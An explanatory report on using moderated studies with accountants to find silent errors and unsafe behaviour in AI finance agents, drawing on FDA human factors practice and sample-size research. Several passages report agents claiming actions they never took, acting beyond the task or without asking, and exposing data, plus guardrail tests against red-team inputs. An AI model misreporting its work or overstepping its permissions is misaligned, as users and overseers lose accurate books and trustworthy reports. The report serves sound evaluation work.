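# Moderated studies with professional users for finding safety and accuracy failures in AI agents before release

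## What a moderated study with professional users is

A moderated study with professional users is a test in which people use a product to do work they do for a living while a researcher watches and asks questions. Makers of software and medical devices have long used this method. Developers of AI agents that do professional work, such as accounting, can use it to find wrong results and unsafe behavior before release.

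In a hypothetical session, a researcher sits beside an accountant from a wholesale company. The accountant closed the books for March some weeks ago, settling and reporting the month's figures. This included reconciling two sets of records that should agree, the payments on the bank statement and the invoices in the company's ledger, by comparing them and explaining every difference. She now gives both tables to an agent and has it reconcile March again.

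The agent chooses the columns to compare, sorts the transactions into matched, possibly matched and unmatched, and writes a short summary. The summary looks fine to her, but she scrolls through the matched lines anyway and stops at one. The agent has matched one customer's payment to another customer's invoice. Both customers owed the same amount that month, which she knows because she spent half an afternoon on the phone about it. The researcher asks whether she would have looked at that line if she hadn't known the story. She says probably not, because she normally goes straight to the exceptions.

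The developer now has a wrong match to trace and fix. The developer also has some evidence that customers will miss errors of this kind, but it is weaker because people often misjudge what they would have done.

The invented agent follows an ordinary routine. *Security and Responsible AI Considerations for Finance Professionals* (Rebouh, 2025), a Microsoft brief, divides a monthly reconciliation into much the same steps: identifying the columns that link the two sets of records, listing what matches and what doesn't, writing a report, and investigating the remaining lines. Rebouh argues that automation leaves accountants more time for the investigation. But they won't investigate a wrong match, because the agent has already taken it off the list.

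### The main terms

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and sometimes changing records. The invented agent only writes a report, but the current preview of Finance Agent, as Microsoft describes it, can also update records in a company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that holds its ledgers, orders and invoices. With such an agent, a mistake may already be in the books when someone first looks, rather than only in a report that no one has read yet.

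In a moderated study, a researcher watches each participant work, in person or by video call, and can ask questions. A professional user is someone whose job includes the task the agent performs. For an agent that reconciles accounts, this excludes the developer's own engineers and any accountant who hasn't reconciled accounts in years.

When the accountant checked the agent's work on her own March figures, she was doing an own-data review, in which a participant checks the agent's output on records from their own work. This is useful because she already knows the answer and much that the tables leave out, such as the phone call.

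Her wrong match is a silent error, a wrong result that looks like a normal one. *Introducing Excel's new COPILOT function*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives a real example from 2025. The function is a spreadsheet formula that passes a request to a language model. One cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, an error of less than 0.1%, and every number in the spreadsheet's final year was wrong. The spreadsheet showed the request but not the arithmetic, so a reader could check only the numbers themselves, which looked about right.

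Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. Microsoft's 2026 documentation for its AI office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, attributes it mainly to the difficulty of detecting mistakes. If so, carelessness is a smaller cause, and telling users to be careful will have limited effect.

Studies also differ in timing and purpose. A formative study takes place during development, to find problems and guide changes. The March session is formative because the developer can change how the agent matches payments, and the next accountant can try the new version. A validation study tests the final design, to show that intended users can use it without serious errors. A serious error found in a formative study is useful because there is still time to fix it, but in a validation study it counts against release.

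### Where the method comes from

Usability testing developed in the 1980s, when computer companies began bringing ordinary users into laboratories and watching them struggle with new software. Researchers borrowed a technique from psychology called think-aloud, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work, which helps explain why someone pressed the wrong key. In-person sessions remained the norm until the mid-2000s, when online platforms offered a cheaper method in which participants do set tasks without a researcher present. This works well enough for finding out whether shoppers can locate the checkout button, but less well for a reconciliation, where an expert's hesitation over one line may be revealing and a researcher has to be there to ask about it.

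Medical device makers had a more urgent reason to watch people work. A nurse who mistypes the rate on an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, can kill the patient even though the pump delivers exactly the rate entered. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, treat such a slip as a design fault if a better layout would have prevented it. Manufacturers therefore run formative studies while they can still change the device, and then a validation study, for which the US Food and Drug Administration has its own rules. The international standard IEC 62366 has covered the whole process since 2007.

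A working pump gives the same rate every time a user enters the same keystrokes, but an agent may handle the same request differently on two occasions, and its result can be wrong even when the user has done everything right. Priyanka Kuvalekar, in *Why UX Research Powers Better Agentic AI*, describes the user of ordinary software as an operator, who directs every action, and the user of an agent as a delegator. In a classic usability test, most of the trouble shows on the screen as wrong clicks and long pauses. Someone who has delegated a reconciliation to an agent may instead sit still for several minutes and then receive a finished report. The researcher most needs to observe how that person decides whether to believe the report.

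### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and no one has to use the results. In 2025, Microsoft ran Agent Mode, an agent for Excel, on the 912 tasks of a benchmark called SpreadsheetBench, and a script marked 57.2% of the results correct. The score is long out of date, but the procedure is still common. It gives an error rate over hundreds of tasks, which a handful of sessions can't, though it doesn't show whether an accountant would have caught the failures.

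Participants in a moderated study are trying to get their work done, unlike red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

A randomized trial gives a product to some people at random and compares them with others, so it can measure an average effect but may show little about how any one task went wrong. Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits to Put Copilot* (2026) reports a trial at Britain's tax authority, which assigned Copilot licenses to staff at random. Employees estimated that they saved about an hour a week on average, but only 45% of those with a license answered the survey. Random assignment doesn't correct for a low response rate, and hours saved don't measure whether the work was right.

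A public preview gives customers an unfinished product and relies on them to report what goes wrong, with no researcher present. Microsoft describes its previews as early access that lets customers give feedback. Customers can report only the errors they notice, so a preview is a poor way to find errors that are easy to miss.

### What Microsoft publishes about its finance agents

Microsoft sells several agents for finance work and publishes short accounts of how it evaluated them. Two of these accounts, both undated, mention studies with professional users. *FAQ for reconciliation with Copilot for Finance (preview)* covers a feature that compares two tables in Excel and sorts the transactions much as the invented agent does. A companion document covers an Outlook feature for collections coordinators, who chase customers for unpaid invoices. In both, Microsoft says in almost identical words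 that it is conducting user studies with finance professionals to gather their experiences, thoughts about quality and suggestions. It also says that it monitors how many people tried the feature, its success rate, and the ratio of positive to negative feedback, and that it did "extensive testing" before releasing the preview.

Microsoft wrote that the studies were under way when customers could already try the features, so the studies may have taken place before release, after it, or both. Neither document gives the number of participants, their tasks or any findings. Microsoft reports collecting opinions, which may not reveal errors, since an accountant can think highly of a tool that has just mismatched two payments.

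The usage data has a similar weakness. Microsoft doesn't define the success rate. If a success is a run that finished and produced a report, the March session counts as one. The feedback ratio depends on what users notice, and a user who misses an error may well click the thumbs-up.

The most informative part of the Microsoft document on reconciliation is its list of known limitations. Excel changes the trailing digits of long numbers to zeros, which can lead the feature to match transactions that don't belong together. For example, two payments whose long reference numbers differ only in the last digit could look the same. A company that uses long reference numbers might run into this problem in its first session, but a test table with short ones would never reveal it. Microsoft also warns that users who accept the suggested matching criteria without enough scrutiny may get misclassified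 transactions and, as a result, an inaccurate summary. Microsoft doesn't explain how it learned of these problems.

Later documentation adds some detail, but little about user studies. When Microsoft (2025) made reconciliation in Excel generally available, with the Outlook feature still in preview, it wrote that organizations in pilots had cut reconciliation time from days to hours and improved their data quality. It did not say how either was measured. Microsoft's *Responsible AI FAQ for Agent management in finance and operations apps (preview)* comes closest to saying that studies preceded release. It claims "extensive user research and testing during each phase" of development of a control panel for setting up and monitoring agents, but describes no study design or findings.

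Microsoft describes testing its newer finance agents differently, by comparing their work with answers from people. Payables Agent turns suppliers' invoices into draft entries for approval. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, testers ran it on hundreds of invoice scenarios and compared its work with that of human reviewers. They also tried malicious invoices on it. Microsoft tested Expense Agent, which reads receipts and drafts expense reports, against outcomes that human reviewers had defined. These comparisons are better evidence of accuracy than opinions are, because there is a right answer to check against. But the reviewers' role was to supply those answers, and neither account describes a researcher watching a bookkeeper decide whether to approve an agent's draft.

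The general documentation is similar. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* refers to manual and automatic testing on "Microsoft internal data and public sources", and its *Frequently asked questions about Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents* mentions benchmark tasks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. For Microsoft 365 Copilot as a whole, Microsoft used language models to judge qualities such as whether the sources support an answer. It also defines performance broadly, as the application performing as users expect, reasoning that two people may disagree about how useful the same output is. That definition is reasonable for a meeting summary but fits reconciliation badly, because a payment either settles a given invoice or doesn't, regardless of what the user expected.

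Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) describes the closest the company comes to an own-data review. Microsoft's finance department uses Copilot in Excel for real work, including accounting, tax and treasury, and tells the product team where it falls short. Before releasing new features, Microsoft also tests them on graded tasks and benchmarks, drawing on real modeling cases from the Financial Modeling Institute, which certifies financial modelers. Finance staff working on their own company's records are well placed to recognize a wrong figure. However, they work for the company that makes the product and use only its books, and Microsoft doesn't mention a researcher observing them.

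None of this documentation describes moderated sessions in which participants check an agent's output on their own records, so there is no basis for crediting Microsoft with that design. Microsoft may still have run such sessions, since companies do plenty of research they never publish. A phrase like "user studies with finance professionals" could cover anything from a few conversations to weeks of observed work on real ledgers. The value of any such study depends on whether it is designed to expose failures, many of which look like correct work, and on what its findings prove about the agent's accuracy in daily use and its safety more widely.

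## Deciding which failures the study must be able to find

An agent can fail in more ways than a researcher can watch for in a session of an hour or two, so the team has to decide beforehand which failures matter most. Medical device makers do this with a use-related risk analysis. They list what the user does with the product and the harm that would follow from doing it wrong. The method suits finance agents fairly well but needs some changes.

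### Use-related risk analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is a standard account of the method. The agency revised it in August 2026, mainly to update definitions. Its expectations on critical tasks and testing did not change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

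The analysis starts with a list of tasks. In the FDA's example, using a blood glucose meter involves seven: the user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do next. An observer can see someone insert a strip badly, but may see no sign that someone has misinterpreted the number. Most of an accountant's work with an agent is similarly hard to observe.

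Next, the team asks how each task could go wrong. It can work forward from a task to the possible errors, or backward from a harm, such as a false set of accounts, to what might cause it. The FDA also suggests looking through complaints about similar products and including someone who has used one.

For each error, the team names the harm and rates its severity. The FDA gives severity more weight than probability, because it is very hard to estimate how often people will make a given mistake. An agent's developer can estimate part of the probability by running the agent thousands of times and counting the wrong matches, but still doesn't know how often accountants will accept them.

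Critical tasks are those that could cause serious harm if someone does them wrongly or fails to do them. In medicine, serious harm includes injury and compromised care. A finance team has to write its own definition, and a loose one is useless because nearly every error in a ledger involves money. The definition might include money paid to the wrong party or accounts that mislead a lender, but exclude a misspelled description. It should also cover small errors that recur every month until they add up to a large one.

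The team defines success for each critical task before testing begins. Otherwise, when a participant overlooks a wrong match, the team may be tempted to excuse the mistake by deciding that the amount was small or that someone would have caught it later.

*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) presents the table in which the FDA now recommends recording all this. Each row gives a task, the possible error, the harm and its severity, and whether the task is critical. It also gives the measure meant to control the risk and the test of whether that measure works. The team keeps updating the table as it learns more. Users often make errors that no analyst predicted, so the team will probably add rows after early sessions.

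For an agent, the table also has to record the agent's mistake and the response that the developer relies on from the user. The FDA's definition of a use error excludes results caused solely by a failure of the device. A false match begins as a failure of the agent, and it does harm when the accountant accepts it.

### How agents fail at finance work

To fill in the column of possible errors, the team needs to know how agents go wrong. Seven kinds of failure cover most of what could matter in finance: wrong figures, the wrong period or entity, false matches, omissions, unauthorized actions, disclosure of data, and regulated advice (advice the law restricts, such as what to invest in). These can overlap, as when an agent takes a figure from the wrong year.

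*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on wrong figures. It examines 190 wrong answers that agents gave to questions about company filings, along with the record of each agent's steps, and classifies each answer by its earliest cause.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
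| Figures that can't be compared, such as different entities or units | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

One agent looked in the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. Another compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. A participant who only checks that the numbers add up would miss nearly all errors like these, so the study has to give participants the source documents and time to open them.

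The percentages are uncertain because a language model assigned each label in a single pass and no person checked the labels. The questions were also about published filings. In a reconciliation, every line has a date and a customer or supplier, so errors of period and entity could well be more common.

Many such failures give no warning. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, scored zero on tasks from three benchmarks, one of them financial. DS-STAR made a silent error in 405 of those runs (69.8%), or about 38% of the 1,054 tasks it attempted. The rate also depends on the agent. RADAR, the researchers' own system, checks operations against the data as it works, and it made 289 silent errors on the same tasks.

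Two of their examples would be familiar to anyone who has reconciled accounts. One agent, asked to put two top-five rankings side by side, paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other. The result was a tidy table of 25 rows, most of them false matches. Another agent lost a whole year of data when it combined two tables, because it kept only the rows that appeared in both. Combining a bank statement and a ledger this way would discard the unmatched lines, which the accountant most needs to see. Nothing on the screen would show that lines were missing, so participants could find the omission only by going back to the full statement.

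An agent can also take unauthorized actions even when its figures are correct. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want, and sorted 6,623 such failures into 23 categories. Agents reported actions they had never taken (10.3% of the failures), did work outside the task (7.5%), took consequential steps without asking (4.2%), and exposed information (2.5%). The taxonomy leaves out cases in which an agent was simply unable to do the task, so it complements the research on wrong figures. The posts lean heavily toward programming, and the percentages are a poor guide to frequency because they bore no relation to what users reported in a follow-up survey.

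In that survey, researchers asked 73 experienced users for an example of an agent falling short. Only 36 described a specific failure of this kind, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When the researchers showed participants written scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each category. A team that only asks accountants what has gone wrong before will probably get a short list, so it should bring scenarios to the interview.

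The respondents also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They were judging descriptions, though, and might do better or worse at noticing a real error.

A guardrail, a filter that flags unsafe text going into or out of a language model, may not catch disclosure or regulated advice. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose guardrails at the financial data company Bloomberg, using material from exercises in which people had tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. In their standard settings, the guardrails caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs and 1% to 12% of the unsafe outputs. Almost all of them let through "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice about a stock market fund.

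The researchers then added finance-specific risks to the guardrails' instructions. The best detection rate rose to 35% of unsafe inputs, but that guardrail also flagged about a third of ordinary business questions, which would make it unusable. Newer filters may do better, but a developer can't assume that a general filter covers the rules of a particular profession. Someone who knows those rules has to help write the list. For a reconciliation agent, the list might include showing one client's ledger to another client of the same accounting firm, or telling a finance manager where to invest spare cash.

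### The hazard table for an invented study

As another invented example, suppose a developer is preparing to release a fuller version of the agent from the March session. The agent still matches bank lines to ledger entries. When it can explain a difference, such as a bank fee missing from the ledger, it now also proposes a journal entry, which records an amount against at least two accounts. Once the accountant approves the entry, the agent posts it (writes it into the ledger).

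The team finds one critical task for each of these functions.

| What the agent does (invented example) | The accountant's critical task | What could go wrong | Serious harm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches bank lines to ledger entries | Review the matches and reject false ones | The agent matches a payment to another customer's invoice, and the accountant accepts it | The company stops collecting a real debt and cuts off a customer who has paid | The accountant rejects every false match that changes what a customer owes |
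| Proposes journal entries | Check the amount, accounts and period before approving | The agent puts a March cost in April, and the accountant approves it | The company reports a false profit to its bank | The accountant corrects or rejects every entry with a wrong amount, account or period |
| Posts approved entries | Confirm that the ledger holds the approved entries and no others | The agent posts an entry twice, or one that nobody approved, and the accountant doesn't notice | The company closes its books on false balances, or pays a supplier twice | The accountant finds and reverses the wrong posting before closing the month |

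Other tasks are not on the list because their failures do little harm. For example, if the accountant uploads a statement in the wrong format, the agent stops and displays an error message, which is only annoying.

The table also affects what the sessions must provide. A journal entry in the wrong month still balances, so the accounting software won't flag it, and the participant needs the invoice to check the date. The agent may also report posting an entry when it hasn't, so the participant has to open the ledger to check. If the session ends at the agent's closing summary, the researchers won't learn whether accountants open the ledger.

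Before testing, the developer should remove the hazards it can. The FDA prefers design changes to protective measures such as alerts, and ranks written warnings and training last. Here the software could block any entry from posting without a recorded approval, which is safer than asking accountants to watch for unapproved entries. The team would still need to check that the block works. No similar block exists for false matches that look right, so the team should probably spend most of the study time on these matches.

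### Conditions for a validation study

Formative sessions can be fairly loose, but for a validation study the FDA sets four conditions:

- The participants represent the intended users.
- They perform all the critical tasks.
- They use the final design.
- The conditions are realistic enough to represent actual use.

The FDA also recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, and it rules out having them think aloud. The results should show no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent.

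An agent makes each of these requirements harder to meet. For example, it may widen the range of users if an office manager who has never reconciled an account starts approving its work. The study is also harder to make realistic, because an accountant who has seen the agent get fifty reconciliations right may check the next one less carefully than a participant who first used it that morning.

The requirement to cover all critical tasks causes a more basic problem, because an agent takes a different path on each run. A researcher testing an infusion pump can set off an alarm whenever the test calls for one. But if an agent happens to make no false matches during a session, the participant never has to reject one, and the session looks like a success even though it didn't test the hazard. The team can show everyone the same recorded run with known errors in it, but then participants can't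 redirect the agent as they would at work. Using both recorded and live runs seems to be the best compromise.

An agent's final design is also hard to define. The FDA counts all the information a device gives its user as part of the user interface, and an agent writes a new summary each time, so part of its interface is never final. The developer can at least hold the model version, instructions and tools constant and record them with the results. But a later change of model may alter both the errors the agent makes and how convincingly it explains them, even if the rest of the interface stays the same.

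The FDA's latest guidance on submissions illustrates the difficulty. Device makers had long been unsure which products needed human factors testing in their applications, as Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, points out. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), which appeared in May and took effect on August 1, sorts applications into three categories:

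- **Category 1:** A change that leaves the interface, users, uses, setting, training and labeling alone needs only a conclusion and a short summary.
- **Category 2:** If there are no critical tasks, or a change doesn't affect them, the maker explains why it is submitting no validation data. The same applies if the interface is simple and the existing safeguards are adequate.
- **Category 3:** If critical tasks are new or affected, and the interface is complex or has a history of errors, the maker should submit a full report with validation results.

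In Fiala and Maiorana's examples, a larger reservoir for an implanted pump falls into Category 2, while a new touchscreen for programming the pump falls into Category 3. Software that detects lesions in the gut falls into Category 1 when its algorithm is improved but its screen is unchanged.

The lesion example makes sense if doctors use the software in the same way whichever algorithm is behind it. The same reasoning could let an agent's developer replace the model without observing any accountants, which would be a mistake if the new model's errors were rarer but harder to spot. But the guidance doesn't recommend skipping the test. In the same presentation, Fiala and Maiorana stress that the categories determine what a maker submits, and that the maker must still decide when to test. They add that artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as a complex interface,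 which is one reason the FDA hasn't defined the term.

The FDA's procedure for modified devices is worth borrowing, although it doesn't bind accounting software companies and even device makers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The maker compares the risk analyses from before and after a change to see which critical tasks the change affects. For the invented agent, a new model could affect both the matches and the proposed entries, so the developer should repeat those parts of the study. If software separate from the model blocks unapproved postings, testing that block may be enough for that failure, but the developer would still have to check for duplicates and false reports of what the agent posted.

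## Recruiting professionals and deciding how many

Participants have to represent the people who will use the agent, and "accountants" is too broad a description to recruit from. In a small company, one bookkeeper may both reconcile the accounts and post the entries. In a larger one, a junior accountant may reconcile the accounts while a financial controller, who runs the accounts department, only approves the result.

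### Defining the user groups

The FDA treats users as distinct groups if they do different tasks with a product, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use it. By this standard, the junior accountant and the controller belong to different groups, because the accountant reviews the agent's matches while the controller may read only its summary.

Experience may matter as much as role. Choi and Xie found that senior accountants tended to step in when an AI system's confidence dropped, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Junior staff were more likely to accept the output even when the system had marked it as uncertain. A study with only senior accountants could therefore make an agent look safer than it will be when junior staff use it. The gap may be smaller for errors the system doesn't flag, because senior accountants get no warning of them.

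Participants' accounting systems affect which errors they encounter, since each system exports dates, reference numbers and negative amounts differently. Their country also affects this, because date formats, tax rules and accounting standards vary. For example, an agent could read 03/04 as March 4 or April 3 and put a cost in the wrong month. For medical devices sold in the United States, the FDA wants participants who live there, because medical practice, units and language differ elsewhere.

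Giving every difference its own group soon requires too many participants. Two roles, two levels of experience, three accounting systems and two countries make 24 groups, or 360 people at the FDA's minimum of 15 each. The hazard table can help the team decide which differences should get their own group. A difference should if it changes a critical task or makes failure at that task much more likely. Within each group, the team can spread participants across the remaining differences. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* did this with only 12 nurses, who varied in type of hospital, department and level of experience.

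### Checking that participants do the job

A job title doesn't prove that someone does the task. *User Testing to Improve Retrieval and Comprehension of Information in Guidelines* tested hospital guidelines on injectable medicines. It accepted only registered nurses and midwives who were authorized to give intravenous medicines and had done so in at least half of their shifts over the previous six months.

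A recruiter looking for accountants could set a similar threshold. Asking applicants which of ten tasks they did last month is better than asking whether they reconcile accounts, because the second question gives away the right answer. The recruiter can then ask about the last discrepancy they had trouble explaining, which people who do the work can usually describe. An own-data review adds another check, because an impostor would struggle to produce a bank statement and the ledger that goes with it.

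The developer's own employees are the easiest people to recruit but among the least suitable. The FDA excludes them from validation studies unless every user of the product is an employee. It allows them in formative studies but warns that they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticize it. *Usability Assessment of an Innovative Device in Infusion Therapy*, a study of a new syringe, went further and recruited only nurses who had never handled the syringe and had no financial tie to its maker or distributor.

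Recruiting through friends and social networks tends to attract enthusiasts. All 12 participants in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) were recruited this way, and all used AI tools every day for writing or editing. Such a group may be fine for trying out new controls on a writing tool, but in a finance study it would leave out accountants whose employers had only just introduced the agent. The effect on the results is hard to predict, since enthusiasts may trust an agent more but also know more about how it fails.

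Existing customers have already chosen the developer's products and learned to work around their faults, while people who gave up on those products are no longer on the customer list. But if the agent is sold as an add-on to the developer's accounting software, existing customers are the intended users. The team should then recruit them but exclude anyone who has used a preview of the agent, unless it wants to study experienced users.

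### Pay, fatigue and trust

Professionals' time is expensive. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a test of an AI product adviser, recruited seven people from an online panel and paid them £10 each, about £15 an hour. That rate is unlikely to attract a financial controller at the end of the month. The team should pay for time, not results, because a bonus for each error found would lead participants to check the agent's work far more carefully than they do in their normal work.

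*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team that was making a chatbot to advise teachers. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks inside the team and interviewed the developers and the teaching experts who worked with them. The experts received hourly pay, but they also joined out of curiosity and trust in their university. One self-described AI skeptic was glad to be included for that reason. A finance study needs skeptics too, but they seldom volunteer for product tests.

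The work tired the experts, eighteen of whom held typed conversations with a simulated teacher. One could manage only two or three conversations at a time, in stints of 15 to 20 minutes, before the problems began to repeat, and started picking out the more interesting ones. Rating the chatbot's answers was so tedious that the developers took over the job. Similar fatigue could distort a reconciliation study, because an accountant who skims the last forty lines from tiredness looks just like one who skims them from too much trust in the agent. Short sessions with varied work make it easier to tell the two apart.

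Some experts also worried about how their knowledge would be used. One spoke of giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" while the developers were "trying to take my job". The worry had some basis, since the team trained the chatbot on 1,000 synthetic conversations modeled on the experts' own. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether contributions will go into training, evaluation or the released product. They also suggest agreements that limit later use, and credit or shared rights for experts whose knowledge shapes the system.

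All the experts came from one university, so accountants may feel differently. But the experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company, and most developers of finance agents are commercial. A vague consent form could deter the more cautious accountants and leave the developer with the enthusiasts.

### The discovery formula

How many people to recruit depends on how hard the failures are to find. Suppose that each participant has the same chance, p, of revealing a particular problem. The chance that one participant doesn't reveal it is 1 − p. If participants don't influence one another, the chance that two in a row fail to reveal it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one participant reveals the problem is therefore:

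1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one participant reveals the problem (p) | Chance of discovery with 5 participants | Chance of discovery with 16 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 83% | 99.7% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 81% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 28% |

Five participants are usually enough to find a problem that nearly one in three people would reveal, and 16 are usually enough for one that one in ten would reveal. Rarer problems need far more participants. A 90% chance of finding a problem that one in 50 would reveal takes 114 participants, the smallest n for which 0.98^n is at most 0.1.

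Silent errors can have a very low p even when they are fairly common, because participants may encounter an error without noticing it. If a false match appears in one ledger in ten, and only one accountant in five notices it, p is 0.02.

### The dispute over five users

Many usability researchers learned that five users are enough. The idea goes back to Robert Virzi, who, according to Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough*, reported in 1992 that four or five users find 80% of usability problems. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), Nielsen and Landauer fitted a formula for problem discovery to data from 11 studies and found that the chance of one user finding a given problem, p, averaged about 0.31. At that rate, five users find roughly 85% of the problems.

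The popular version of the five-user rule leaves out much of its reasoning. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) recommended spending the budget for 15 people on three rounds of five and improving the design after each round, so that later rounds would show whether the changes had worked and find problems that earlier rounds had missed. This is sensible for a formative study. Nielsen also warned that the formula applies only to similar users who use a product in similar ways.

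The values behind the 0.31 average vary a lot, and some come from studies in which evaluators inspected a design without watching any users. For a suite of office programs, which is closer to an accounting agent than most of the other products, p was only 0.12. At that rate, five users would find 47% of the problems. Tests with fifteen people revealed 145 problems in the suite, 76 of which appeared with only one person. Nielsen and Landauer thought that 15 might have been too few.

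Even when the average p is correct, the formula can overestimate how many problems users will find. Suppose half the problems in a product have a p of 0.60 and the other half a p of 0.02. The average is 0.31, so the formula predicts that five users will find 84% of them. They would find about 99% of the obvious problems and 10% of the obscure ones, or 54% overall. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* therefore limits the 85% figure to problems that affect more than a third of users.

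Spool and Schroeder disagreed in a 2001 paper, arguing that five users is "nowhere near enough". Perfetti describes a test behind this objection, in which 18 people, each with a different shopping list, bought CDs from an online shop. They ran into 247 obstacles. The first five people found only 35% of the problems, and new ones, some serious, kept appearing until the end. The testers extrapolated that the site had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 sessions.

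Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Usability tests had traditionally used well-defined tasks (Syntagm, 2001), but the CD buyers pursued their own aims and took different routes through the site. A review in which accountants use their own data resembles the CD test, because each accountant brings a different ledger.

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people on a single program, which Fox (2015) identifies as a weekly time sheet system. For each sample size, Faulkner then drew 100 random samples from the 60 people and counted how many of the known problems the people in each sample had found.

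| People in the sample | Lowest share of known problems found | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

The average result for five people matches the old rule. But a team that tests a single group of five could, with bad luck, miss nearly half the problems.

### The FDA's minimum of 15

The FDA cited Faulkner's results in 2016 in support of its minimum of 15, which it called a practical one, and said that some devices may need more. It did not derive the number from the discovery formula, because it considers the formula's assumptions unrealistic:

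- **A fixed, known p:** A team can't know beforehand how likely people are to meet a problem, or even what all the problems are.
- **The same p for everyone:** The chance varies with a person's skill and experience, how often they do the task, and the conditions they work in.
- **Independent problems:** Meeting one problem can change the chance of meeting another.

All three assumptions also fail in finance. For example, an accountant who spots one false match may start checking every line and find errors they would otherwise have missed. Participants may also not be independent. Two accountants from the same company share customers and spreadsheet templates, so their sessions may expose the same errors. The team should recruit from different companies where it can.

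Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014), in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, criticized an earlier draft of the guidance for replacing one magic number of participants with another. They also noted that other researchers couldn't examine Faulkner's original data. They proposed that manufacturers estimate p as the sessions proceed and add participants until the estimated share of problems found reaches a target.

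The number of participants can also depend on how much a missed error would cost. In *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective*, Caron, Vandewalle and colleagues weighed the cost of each extra participant against the manufacturer's expected losses from undetected errors. With an emergency adrenaline injector, they estimated after 20 participants that they should test 100 in total, but after 90 they found that further testing was no longer worth the cost. By this reasoning, an agent that posts entries for thousands of companies should have a larger study than one that only writes a report.

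### Why 97% does not apply to an agent

Studies of AI products sometimes cite figures like Faulkner's. *CollaClassroom* (2025), a study of a learning platform built on language models, justifies its small sample partly by citing a research finding that ten users can identify over 95% of interface problems.

Faulkner's 97% is a share of the problems that 60 people found in one time sheet program. The program had the same faults for every user, so the combined list could serve as the total. No such list exists for an agent, because its errors depend on the data. A company whose customers never owe the same amount may never see the false match from the March session, and the sixteenth ledger may contain a kind of transaction that the other fifteen lacked. Agents also vary between runs, and *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) points out that this variation undermines the consistency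 and comparability that laboratory studies depend on.

Faulkner's figure is a better guide to the parts of the product that stay the same, such as a confusing approval button. Fifteen accountants would probably reveal most faults in those parts, but they would bring only fifteen sets of books, so the study could miss failures that occur only with other books.

In the invented study of the reconciliation agent, the developer recruits 16 accountants, one more than the FDA's minimum for a single group. They all reconcile accounts every month and use the same accounting system, but work for different companies in the same country. None has tried the agent before. Some are junior and some senior, so the researchers can look for differences between them, but neither group alone meets the FDA's minimum. The study will probably reveal a false match that each accountant has a one-in-ten chance of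 exposing. If that chance is one in fifty, the study will probably miss the false match, even with a few more accountants.

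## Choosing the data: participants' own records, synthetic records and planted errors

The accountants in a study can reconcile records from their own work or synthetic records that the developer writes for a fictional company. In either case, the developer can plant known errors to measure how often the accountants notice a wrong result.

### Participants' own records

Real books contain difficulties that nobody designed. A customer pays three invoices at once and deducts a discount that no one agreed to, or the bank cuts a description short. Companies also have unwritten rules that the accountant knows but the tables don't contain, such as always applying a certain customer's payments to the oldest invoice. Microsoft acknowledges a similar gap in its Excel reconciliation feature, which has limited ability to explain how to resolve differences because it lacks business context.

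*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index alone would have shown a company which models were ahead, but not whether their work was good enough to use.

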